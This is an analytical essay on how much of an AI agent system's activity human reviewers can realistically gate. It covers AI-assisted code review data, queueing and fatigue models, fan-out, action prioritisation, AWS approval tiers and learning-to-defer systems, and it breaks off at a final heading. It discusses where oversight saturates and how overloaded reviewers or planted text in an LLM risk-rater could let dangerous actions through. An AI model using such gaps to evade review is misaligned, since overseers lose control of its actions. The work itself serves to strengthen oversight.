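*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the level before the mandate. AI may not have caused all of that increase, since the study's main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold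 increase to adopting the tools and continuing to use them, and some of its other methods give a smaller effect.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Review changed in several ways:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
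| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

People continued to approve about half of all pull requests without writing anything. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

These figures suggest that each person did a nearly fixed amount of careful review. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the share that received a comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with comments rose by about two thirds. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number per reviewer rose by only about 11%. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. These results are rough, because the starting months for volume and for review may differ slightly.

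Three commented reviews a month is far below a person's limit. These reviewers also wrote code, and their employer measured them by how much of it they merged. Their capacity for review depended on the time they gave it, as it does for the developer who can spare one hour a day for permission prompts. An approval without comments can also be careful, since a good change may need none.

### What flat revert rates can show

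A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because the change broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have increased if weaker review had let through a lot of obviously broken code. After AI-written changes, authors were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. This seems to be evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues conclude.

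It isn't evidence that review still worked as well as before. The share of changes that are faulty and get through is:

escaped faults = share of changes with a fault × (1 − catch rate)

If 10% of changes have a fault and reviewers catch 60% of those, 4% of all changes get through with a fault. If AI tools improve until only 5% of changes have a fault, but reviewers catch just 20% of those, the result is still 4%. So you can't tell from a flat revert rate how well people are reviewing.

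Reverts also include only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to undo. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and developers may fix a known fault with a new change instead. With fewer people reading the code, there are fewer chances to notice faults. Even at a steady rate, incidents increase as output grows. By the study's estimate, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold as output rose 1.8-fold.

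The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%. He and his colleagues describe it as essentially flat, though the share not accepted rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is weak evidence about quality either way, because the company had begun to let software approve some changes automatically, so the rate depended partly on the approval process whose quality was in question.

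Revert rates would be even less informative for agent actions because some, such as emailing the wrong customer or paying the wrong account, can't be undone the way a code change usually can.

### Less review where more is due

Open-source projects show a similar decline in review, though not among all contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations involved in AI and measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

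The rate fell below 30% for the most automated group, which the paper calls fleet operators. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before agent tools were in use, so part of the difference comes from who these people are and the projects they work on.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. About two thirds of them came from contributors who had no ownership of the code they were changing. Projects approved such contributions faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A project short of reviewers would do better to give non-owners' changes more scrutiny than core members' changes, since people who know the code least are presumably more likely to break it.

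People can sign off on cases without reviewing them. In 2010 it emerged that employees of several large US mortgage companies had been signing foreclosure affidavits in bulk, swearing to personal knowledge of borrowers' files they had not read. A count of signed affidavits would have suggested that a person had checked every case.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to prevent this by describing what an overseer must be able to do. It covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For certain systems that identify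 people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed the dates from which these duties apply.

Article 14 sets no maximum number of decisions per day and no minimum time for each. It does require oversight to be effective and proportionate to the risk, so a company whose overseer approves 2,000 high-risk outputs a day might struggle to show that it complies. An inspector can check a slide limit by counting, but would need evidence of how well the overseer reviews to establish a breach of Article 14. The article also doesn't apply to the many coding agents that fall outside the high-risk category.

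### What carries over to agent actions

The table puts the professions side by side. The minutes per prescription assume an eight-hour day.

| Work | Items per person | Minutes per item | How common problems are | Volume and errors | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical slides, in Elsheikh and colleagues | 88 to 118 a day | 5.0 to 3.7 | About 10% abnormal, under 1% high-grade | Fewer abnormalities found at higher speed | 100 a day in the US, with half-slides |
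| Prescriptions, in Shao and colleagues | 52 a day | About 9, with dispensing | Pharmacists query 0.3% | About 2% fewer queries per extra daily prescription; mixed for dispensing errors | Norms of 40 or 70 a day in Taiwan |
| On-call scans, in Bruls and Kwee | Not reported | Varies with the scan | Not measured | Not measured | No uniform maximum |
| Pull requests, in He and colleagues | About 3 commented reviews a month | Not measured | Not measured | Smaller share reviewed; reverts flat | None reported |

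In the two professions with daily caps or norms, people make tens of decisions a day, up to about a hundred, and spend several minutes on each, as the time formula predicts. None of the studies found a daily volume at which performance suddenly collapsed.

In most ways, these professionals are better placed to review well than a typical reviewer of agent actions. A cytotechnologist has trained for the job, examines the same kind of object all day and has no other task to finish. Colleagues recheck some of the slides, and a supervisor reviews the results every six months. The pharmacists in Taiwan learned whether the doctor had accepted each suggestion. A developer with a coding agent may see a file deletion, a database query and a network request within a minute, and rarely finds out which approvals were mistakes. If trained screeners find less when they cut their time from five minutes to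 under four, we shouldn't assume that a developer can hurry through complicated actions without a similar loss.

Some agent actions take less time to review than a slide. A slide takes minutes because the screener has to search for a few abnormal cells among many normal ones. A command that lists the files in a folder needs no search, so someone who knows the system can judge it in seconds. A limit of 100 slides therefore doesn't imply a limit of 100 commands, or that a person could review 100 plans of twenty steps each, which might take longer than the slides.

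Such different decisions could be combined into one total by weighting them, as cytology does when it counts some slides as half. An employer might count a routine command as a tenth of a decision, a change to a customer database as one and a long plan as five, and limit the total. But the weights have to come from timing people at a pace where they still catch problems. Under the US rule, a screener who finds nothing suspicious in any slide may examine 200 in a day, because each counts as half a slide. Elsheikh estimates that this allows 53 seconds to look at each one.

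## How much of an agent system people can gate

A reviewer who makes 126 sound decisions a day may cover everything that one small agent system does, or almost nothing of what a large one does. The gated share is the fraction of actions that a person decides on before they run. It equals the number of decisions that the reviewers have time for, divided by the number of actions:

gated share = reviewers × usable minutes / (review time × actions per day)

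Suppose a company's agents take 4,000 actions a day and one person reviews them for six hours. If the reviewer spends 70% of that time on decisions, that is 252 minutes. The last column shows how many such reviewers the company would need to cover all 4,000 actions.

| Review time | Actions one person reviews | Gated share | Reviewers for full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 25 | 0.6% | 159 |
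| 2 minutes | 126 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 30 seconds | 504 | 12.6% | 8 |

The company could also send all 4,000 actions to one person and call the system fully gated, but that person would have only 5.4 seconds per action, even working six hours without a pause. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent a median of three times as long on the plain prompt and still approved more than half of the harmful proposals.

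An experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles suggests that such a gate can add little when the person approves everything without careful review. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues had software propose new plans for four vehicles that searched for targets, and a person had to approve each plan. Nine people reviewed the plans when prompted and changed about 30% of them. For comparison, one operator accepted every plan, generally in less than half a second. The nine reviewers found up to 50% more targets than that operator. They did no better at destroying the targets, a step that followed fixed rules.

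The nine were also the best performers among 31 participants. The researchers left the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes, out of the comparison. An average participant would probably have added less.

Even when the review is real, the gated share is not the share of harm that people stop:

share of harm stopped = share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer × catch rate

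If a reviewer gates 126 of the company's 4,000 actions (3.2%) and catches 76% of the harmful ones among them, the share of all harmful actions stopped depends on how the company picks the 126. The reviewer stops 2.4% if the company picks at random and 38% if a filter gets half of all harmful actions into the 126.

### Why a reviewer needs idle time

The example leaves 30% of the reviewer's day free because requests don't arrive evenly. Three agents may need a decision in the same minute, and then none for 15 minutes. The reviewer can't use quiet periods to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, so agents have to wait during busy periods even when there is enough time in the day for every request.

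In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and review times vary widely. The average wait before a review begins is then:

average wait = review time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

As utilisation approaches 100%, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula to two-minute reviews over a six-hour day. The last column gives the total time agents spend stalled, including the two minutes of each review.

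| Utilisation | Decisions per day | Average wait | Agent-hours stalled per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 2 min | 6 |
| 70% | 126 | 4.7 min | 14 |
| 80% | 144 | 8 min | 24 |
| 90% | 162 | 18 min | 54 |
| 95% | 171 | 38 min | 114 |

Going from 70% to 90% adds 36 decisions, but agents spend another 40 hours stalled. These are long-run averages for a queue that carries over from one day to the next, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty queue would not see the full delays in the bottom rows. The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly two minutes, and longer if requests came in bursts.

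When reviews need more than 100% of the reviewer's time, the backlog grows. At two minutes each, reviewing 4,000 actions would take about 22 times the reviewer's six hours. Soon the agents stop, someone lets the actions run unreviewed, or the reviewer speeds up.

An agent waiting for approval uses little computing power, so the harm from a delay depends mostly on who needs its work. A ten-minute delay doesn't matter overnight if nobody needs the result before morning, but a developer sitting in front of the agent loses that time or has to switch to another task and back. A long delay can also make an approval unsafe, because other agents may have changed the files since the agent proposed its action.

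As agents get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If review takes one hour of a ten-hour job, the job can get at most ten times faster, even if agents finish their part instantly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become Anthropic's bottleneck.

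### The evidence for 70%

The 70% figure comes from research on people who control aircraft, missiles and drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The queue formula doesn't single out 70%. Its average wait rises without a jump, from 2.3 times the review time at 70% to four times at 80%.

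*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) describes where the figure came from. In 1978 Schmidt modelled air traffic controllers as a queue and found that the average delay climbed rapidly as they went from 65% to 75% busy. This finding concerns delay, and much of it may follow from the arithmetic above. Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 study comes closer to measuring the quality of decisions. It found that people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study of people controlling several drones found the same.

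Lee and colleagues' own experiment showed no threshold. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions, with short breaks between periods of work. The chance of an error rose in a straight line with utilisation, from about 28% when students had been busy a third of the time to about 36% when they had been busy 90% of the time. Utilisation also rose with the time since the last break, so either may have caused the rise in errors. Errors did not build up over trials of up to 20 minutes.

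Being well under 70% busy doesn't guarantee good work either. The nine reviewers in the unmanned vehicle experiment were busy only 44% of the time, not counting monitoring. They still covered less ground and found fewer targets when the software prompted them every 30 seconds than when it prompted them every two minutes. The interruptions may have caused this, but the vehicles also had more time to search when plans changed less often, so Cummings and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to the people.

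70% is a sensible planning figure, mainly because it keeps waits short. The evidence that judgement gets worse at that point comes from tasks where the situation keeps changing while the operator thinks. A permission prompt doesn't change unless the files behind it do, so a reviewer whose agents can wait might work at 80% or 85% without making more mistakes.

### How many agents one person can supervise

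Robotics researchers have asked a similar question about robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. The number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. Cummings and Mitchell give the usual formula:

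fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs a two-minute review, the reviewer can serve ten other agents while it works, which makes eleven in all. This number, the fan-out, assumes 100% utilisation, because eleven agents that each need two minutes out of every 22 take up all of the reviewer's time. A reviewer who wants to stay within 70% can take on only seven.

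For Claude Code, the time the agent works without human intervention can serve as a rough neglect time. Its median is about 45 seconds and has stayed fairly stable, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. With the 33-second reviews from Hossain and colleagues' study, the fan-out is 2.4. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. For a 45-minute stretch, the fan-out is 83 if the review still takes 33 seconds but only 5.5 if it takes ten minutes, and an agent that has worked that long has probably produced more to check.

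A reviewer can have a high fan-out while gating only a small share of the agents' actions. An agent that works alone for 45 minutes may run hundreds of commands without a person seeing any of them beforehand. If a company doubles the neglect time by removing half of the gates, each reviewer can supervise about twice as many agents but decides on about half as many of each agent's actions.

The formula also assumes that the person notices at once when a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time that it spends waiting:

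fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They tested this with 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Solving a drone's problem took 82 seconds on average. A drone waited 35 seconds for help if the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds if the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

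The smallest cut was for software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. It did worse than expected when the mission changed often, because people focused on perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are very rough.

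Approval gates avoid most of this problem, because an agent that stops at a gate sends the reviewer a request, so nobody has to notice that it needs attention. The 264 seconds are more relevant when an agent goes wrong between gates, where the reviewer gets no prompt.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports estimates that one person can supervise from two to 12 vehicles. In its experiment, 24 people each monitored three to nine simulated self-driving vehicles and passed any that needed help to someone else. They did best with five to seven and could cope with nine for a while. People with only three tended to micromanage and often handed over vehicles that didn't need help. A reviewer with too few agents might likewise reject more harmless proposals. These numbers don't set a daily limit on decisions, because seven vehicles could need help ten times in a day or a thousand.

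### A model of a tiring reviewer

So far the reviewer has been equally reliable all day. Turan's simulation adds the assumption that reliability falls with the number of reviews. Software gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates the action, or sends it to a person, if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold escalates more actions. The person catches everything up to a capacity C, and then gets worse by two percentage points with each review until only a fifth of the danger is caught:

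reliability at review n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches the minimum of 20% by the 65th. A dangerous action gets through if the software lets it run or the tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried every threshold to find the one that let the least danger through.

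| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating every action is less safe than escalating about two thirds of them. The extra requests are mostly about actions the software rates as low-risk, and each one makes the reviewer less reliable on the dangerous actions that come later. An adversary could exploit an overloaded reviewer for the same reason.

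However, the table doesn't support capping daily reviews at C. For a reviewer with a capacity of ten, the safest policy sends 64% of 125 actions to review, which is 80 reviews, or 70 over capacity. That reviewer's catch rate falls to its 20% floor by the 50th review. A person who catches a fifth of dangerous actions is still better than a filter that lets them run, as long as the extra reviews don't make too many other reviews worse.

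The result also depends on the order in which the actions are reviewed. If the reviewer took the riskiest first, escalating more would only add low-risk actions at the end, where the extra work couldn't affect earlier reviews. The reviewer would catch at least a fifth of the danger among the added actions, so escalating everything would be safest. But agents make requests as they work, and a reviewer usually can't hold the first one until the last arrives, so Turan's version is more realistic in that respect.

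More seriously, nobody has measured the numbers behind the curve. Turan assumed the capacities, the slope and the floor, picked the 125 actions by hand and tested no people. Steady detection over 200 mammograms suggests that the slope may be zero for some experts, in which case escalating everything would be safest. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, and acknowledges that this is optimistic. Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session.

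The actions are also unusual. Turan counts 83 of the 125 as dangerous, and 52 of those should have had someone's approval but didn't necessarily have to be stopped. The software judged these hard cases badly, and had to escalate nearly every safe action to catch every dangerous one.

Turan presents the finding as a consequence of the assumptions. It is useful for showing that adding approval gates can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in roughly this way, but it doesn't justify escalating 64% of a company's actions. In the example with 4,000 actions, that would be 2,560 reviews a day, nearly all of them by someone at the 20% floor.

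Combining the two calculations favors the faster reviewer, who catches more danger in total even with this steep assumed decline. With C at 25, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each action makes 25 reviews and never tires. One who spends two minutes makes 126 reviews with an average reliability of 48%, which would catch as much danger as 61 perfect reviews if the danger were evenly spread. One who spends 30 seconds makes 504 reviews, worth about 136 perfect ones. But Turan's formula gives a fresh 30-second review the same reliability as a ten-minute one, which the evidence on hurried review contradicts.

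### A platform with 30,000 agents

Figures Anthropic published in September 2026 about its own agents suggest the scale reviewers may face. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs. That month it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, as CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

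A billion decisions in August is about 32 million a day, or a little over 1,000 for each of the 30,000 agents. The 4,000 actions in the example are about a day's work for four of these agents. With two-minute reviews, gating all 32 million would take about 256,000 reviewers working seven days a week. Thirty-second reviews would still take 64,000. Many of the billion decisions were probably trivial, such as opening a file. But a company would have to exclude all but one in 250,000 before one person could spend two minutes on each of the rest.

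People could check everything the monitor blocks. A block rate of one in 47,000 comes to roughly 690 blocks a day, which six reviewers could cover at two minutes per block. This would reveal harmless actions the monitor blocked by mistake but not harmful ones it let through, and the low block rate doesn't show how many of those there were.

Anthropic has a second automated system that reviews agents' activity after it happens. Mint reports that the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a person. One full-time reviewer with 252 usable minutes a day could spend 25 minutes on each of those 50. That is enough time for a careful investigation, but these cases don't count towards the gated share because the actions have already happened.

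Reid and colleagues list this problem among the ways that systems of many agents can fail, because oversight becomes saturated faster than people can step in. People could never realistically have reviewed every action on Anthropic's platform. They can set the monitor's rules, investigate its alerts and decide on the few actions that deserve a gate. Anthropic's figures don't include how many actions, if any, had to wait for a person.

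### When more reviewers help

The formula for the gated share assumes that two reviewers have exactly twice the capacity of one. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2013) ask whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. For approval gates, the team's effort can be slightly more than that sum or much less.

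Reviewers who share a queue can each handle more requests than one working alone, without making agents wait longer, because they cover for each other. If one reviewer is busy 70% of the time with two-minute reviews, agents wait 4.7 minutes on average. If two equally busy reviewers share a queue, the average wait falls to 1.9 minutes, because an agent waits only when both are occupied. With eight reviewers, it falls to about 14 seconds.

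This works only if any reviewer can take any request. Suppose a fifth of the requests concern a database that only one of the eight reviewers understands. Eight people who are each busy 70% of the time do the work of 5.6 fully busy ones. A fifth of that is 1.12, so the database expert would have to be busy 112% of the time. That person's queue would keep growing while the other seven had time to spare. The company would need to hire or train a second database expert, because another generalist couldn't review those requests.

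Reviewers also have to coordinate when the actions they judge are connected. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice case, one reviewer could approve copying the invoice rows into report.csv, and another could approve sending report.csv to the auditor. Each decision looks reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the other, but together they send the invoice rows to the auditor. To catch such combinations, reviewers must read each other's decisions, or the company must send all of an agent's requests to the same person, which loses some of the advantage of a shared queue.

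Coordination takes time, and the time grows with the team. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer spends 1% of the day keeping up with each colleague:

effective reviewers = n × (1 − 0.01 × (n − 1))

Eight people then do the work of 7.4, and 32 do the work of 22. The total peaks at about 25 with a team of 50, after which each new member takes more time from the others than they add. A team of any size would therefore be unable to gate all 4,000 actions at two minutes each, which takes the work of 32 reviewers. If the agents' work falls into separate projects, the company can avoid most of this loss by giving each project its own small team. It can't if the agents all change the same code or use the same accounts.

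Larger teams also apply less consistent standards. Turan used a language model to simulate three reviewers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If human reviewers disagree as much, whether a risky action runs will depend partly on which reviewer is free.

A company may instead have two people check each action. That halves the gated share but should raise the catch rate. If each reviewer catches 70% of harmful proposals and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss one is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so together they catch 91%.

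Reviewers who see the same screen are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose that a fifth of harmful proposals look harmless to anyone who reads the prompt, because the evidence is in a file that the prompt doesn't show. A reviewer who catches 87.5% of the others still catches 70% overall. But two such reviewers together catch only 79%, and no number of them will catch more than 80% unless at least one opens the file.

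## Which actions should reach a person

One reviewer with 252 usable minutes can't decide on all 4,000 actions that the example company's agents take in a day. The company has to choose which ones to put in the queue, and time spent on a routine edit leaves less for a database deletion.

### What a minute of review is worth

A review prevents a loss only if the action is harmful, the reviewer rejects it, and nobody could have undone the damage afterwards. It also has costs, because the agent waits for an answer and the reviewer sometimes rejects harmless work. Dividing the net benefit by the review time gives a figure for comparing different kinds of action:

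value per minute = (probability of harm × unrecoverable loss × catch rate − cost of delay − cost of false rejections) / review time

The rule divides by time because the company is short of reviewer time. If a minute spent on deletions prevents $10 of losses and a minute spent on messages prevents $2, moving one minute from messages to deletions prevents another $8 of losses. The company can keep moving minutes until the reviewer has covered every deletion. Turan lists as future work a similar policy based on the expected benefit of a review and the reviewer's remaining attention.

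The table applies the rule to the 4,000 actions, leaving out delay and false rejections for now. All the figures are invented. A production deletion removes data from the live system that customers use.

| Class | Actions a day | Probability of harm | Unrecoverable loss | Catch rate | Review time | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production deletions | 5 | 2% | $50,000 | 70% | 10 min | $70 |
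| External messages | 60 | 0.5% | $2,000 | 60% | 2 min | $3 |
| Project file edits | 3,935 | 1% | $5 | 30% | 30 s | $0.03 |

Reviewing every deletion and message takes 170 minutes a day and prevents an average of $3,860 of the $5,797 in daily losses that the agents would otherwise cause, or two thirds. Only 1.6% of actions have to wait for the reviewer's approval. Counting harmful actions instead of losses would make the same reviewer look useless, because the agents take about 40 harmful actions a day and the reviewer stops one every four days. Of those 40, 39 are file edits that cause only small losses.

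The costs of delay and mistaken rejections, on the right of the formula, can change which actions should reach a person. Reviewing a message prevents $6 of losses on average. If the message waits five minutes at 50 cents a minute, and the reviewer rejects 5% of harmless messages at a cost of $20 each, those costs total about $3.50. That leaves about $2.50, or $1.25 per minute of review. Reviewing a file edit prevents only 1.5 cents of losses, so almost any delay would cost more than the review saves.

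The reviewer could use the other 82 minutes to approve or reject 164 file edits, but that would prevent less than $2.50 of losses a day and hold up the agents. Spending longer on the deletions is probably better. If ten more minutes on each deletion raise the catch rate from 70% to 80%, they prevent another $100 of losses per deletion, or $10 a minute. That is more than the first two minutes on a message are worth, so a company should apply the rule to each additional block of time and not only to whole classes of action. The extra time helps only if the reviewer has more evidence to examine, such as a list of the programs that still use the data.

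The longer deletion reviews take 50 minutes. The remaining 32 minutes could go to checking a random sample of file edits after they have run, mainly for the information this provides. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly recommends concentrating a fixed amount of attention on fewer cases, though its author has not measured the benefit.

Because requests arrive one at a time, the company would in practice set a minimum value per minute and raise it on busy days. On a day with 30 deletions, for example, the reviewer would need 300 minutes for those alone and would review no messages.

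The company also needs a default for actions that don't get reviewed that day. An unreviewed deletion costs $1,000 on average, so it should wait until the next day unless running it now is worth more than that. An unreviewed message costs $10 on average, so many messages are probably worth sending without review.

### What moves an action up the list

A mistake does less lasting damage if it can be undone. If the company has a tested backup, a wrong deletion may cost only $500 in staff time and downtime. The value of reviewing the deletion then falls from $70 a minute to 70 cents, which is less than the value of reviewing a message. A backup helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the backup expires, so an action that fails silently is less reversible than it seems.

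Reviewing an action is worth more when the action reaches more people. If a wrong message costs $2,000 per recipient, a mailing to 100 customers puts $200,000 at risk. Reviewing that mailing is worth $300 a minute, more than reviewing a deletion.

Novelty affects the probability of harm. When an agent first uses a tool or works on an unfamiliar system, its past record is a poor guide to how often it will go wrong there. Reviewing these early actions also helps predict how later actions of the same kind will go. New kinds of action therefore deserve more review at first than the formula implies, and less once they have a record.

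The reviewer's knowledge affects both the catch rate and the review time. Suppose someone who doesn't know the database needs 20 minutes per deletion and catches 20% of the harmful ones. Their review is worth $10 a minute, a seventh of the usual reviewer's. Someone who can't judge an action adds nothing by reviewing it, however dangerous the action is, so the company should send the request to another person or block it.

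For this reason, the riskiest action isn't always the best one to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same point about checking AI-written answers when there is time for only a few. Sorting by risk puts the answers most likely to be wrong first. The paper's scoring rule also includes how serious an error is, how easily the reviewer can correct it and how much effort the review takes, so a moderately risky answer that is easy to correct can rank above a riskier one. The paper tests the rule on a benchmark and makes no claim about how people behave. Ease of correction probably matters less at an approval gate, where a reviewer can stop a harmful action without knowing how to fix it.

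### Simpler tiers

Few companies have estimates of all these quantities. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* needs fewer of them, because it recommends three tiers based only on impact and reversibility:

- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without a person.
- Notify actions are medium-risk, and run while the operator is told about them.
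- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person's explicit approval.

In the example, the deletions would need approval and the file edits would run without it, as under the priority rule. Notification is useful for actions that someone can still stop or undo, because the agent doesn't have to wait. But an operator who gets hundreds of notifications a day may stop reading them.

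AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests a stricter baseline. Only read-only operations run without approval, low-risk writes need one reviewer's approval, and payments, deletions and external communications need stricter approval. If the company treated its file edits as low-risk writes, reviewing them would take 1,968 minutes a day, the work of nearly eight full-time reviewers, and prevent about $59 of losses. A company with this many edits would presumably have to let most of them run without approval.

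The tiers don't cover what to do when there are more "approve" requests than a person can handle. Deletions and messages could both be in that tier, though a minute spent reviewing a deletion is worth 23 times as much as a minute spent reviewing a message. The tiers also don't account for how long a review takes or how likely the reviewer is to spot the problem.

Their advantage is that software can enforce them with fixed rules. AWS warns against letting a language model assign the risk level if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because an attacker could plant text that causes it to mark a dangerous request as safe. The final risk level should come from fixed rules, with a language model's assessment as an optional input. AWS's guidance also includes signals such as the time of day, request frequency and recent anomalies.

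The same precaution applies to the priority rule. A company could set the loss based on the type of action and the resource it affects, and let a language model raise but never lower the estimated probability of harm. The priority rule can then determine the boundaries between tiers and the order of "approve" requests.

### Software that learns when to ask

A company could train software to decide which cases need a person, rather than write the rule by hand. Researchers call this learning to defer. For each case, the software estimates its own chance of being right and the person's, and hands the case over if the person's is higher. If the software estimates its own chance at 80%, it defers to someone who gets 90% of such cases right, but not to someone who gets 70% right. A filter that sends people every low-confidence case would not account for the reviewer's accuracy.

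The basic method has no limit on workload. If one expert is better than the software and all colleagues at everything, that expert gets every case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address this with a system called DeCCaF. One model estimates whether each case is fraudulent, and another learns from past decisions how likely each expert is to be right. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, to maximize the expected number of correct decisions within everyone's capacity. The models give expensive mistakes more weight during training.

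Considering a batch of cases together can lead to more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose analysts A and B each have time for one case. On the first case, A has a 95% chance of being right and B has 90%. On the second, A has 90% and B has 55%. If the software gives A the first case because A is slightly better at it, B gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.5. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.8.

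Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts from a set of one million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated fraud analysts and one piece of software shared the alerts. In one scenario, a missed fraud counted as much as about 18 wrongly rejected customers. Mistakes in that scenario were equivalent to 4.58 missed frauds per 100 alerts when the software decided alone, 4.0 when cases went to analysts and software at random, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Across all scenarios, Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% in weighted mistakes.

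In one of the six scenarios, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment because its model of the analysts could not reliably predict who would be right. DeCCaF also measures capacity as a number of cases. For agent approvals, the limit should be in minutes, because one review might take 30 seconds and another ten minutes.

DeCCaF treats an expert as equally reliable all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption in a system called FALCON, which counts the cases it has already sent to a person. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up, then becomes less accurate along an S-shaped curve that levels off at a minimum. Sending a case now can make the person less accurate on later ones, so FALCON has to account for harder cases that may follow. It learns by trial and error over sequences of 100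 or 200 images, with a penalty for sending the person too many or too few.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods, using a score that averages accuracy over different splits of the work between software and person. When the simulated person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, FALCON scored 72.4 and the best of the other methods scored 67.4. When accuracy stayed above 80% throughout, the scores were 79.6 and 78.8. Tracking fatigue therefore helps much more if reviewers tire quickly.

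The evidence on whether people get worse as they review more cases is mixed. Zhang and colleagues checked FALCON against a 1997 study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. But the much larger English study of breast screening found no drop in cancer detection across 200 mammograms. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session. A company that adopted FALCON's curve without testing its own reviewers could withhold cases from people who were still doing well.

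*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes software that adjusts how much it defers to an expert based on whether the expert has been right recently, without assuming an accuracy curve. It did consistently better than standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts, some of whom followed the accuracy curves of real people labelling images. The method would be hard to use at an approval gate, because the company seldom finds out whether a decision was right. The software also learns about the expert only from the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases after a run of mistakes, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

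### How often to check a long task

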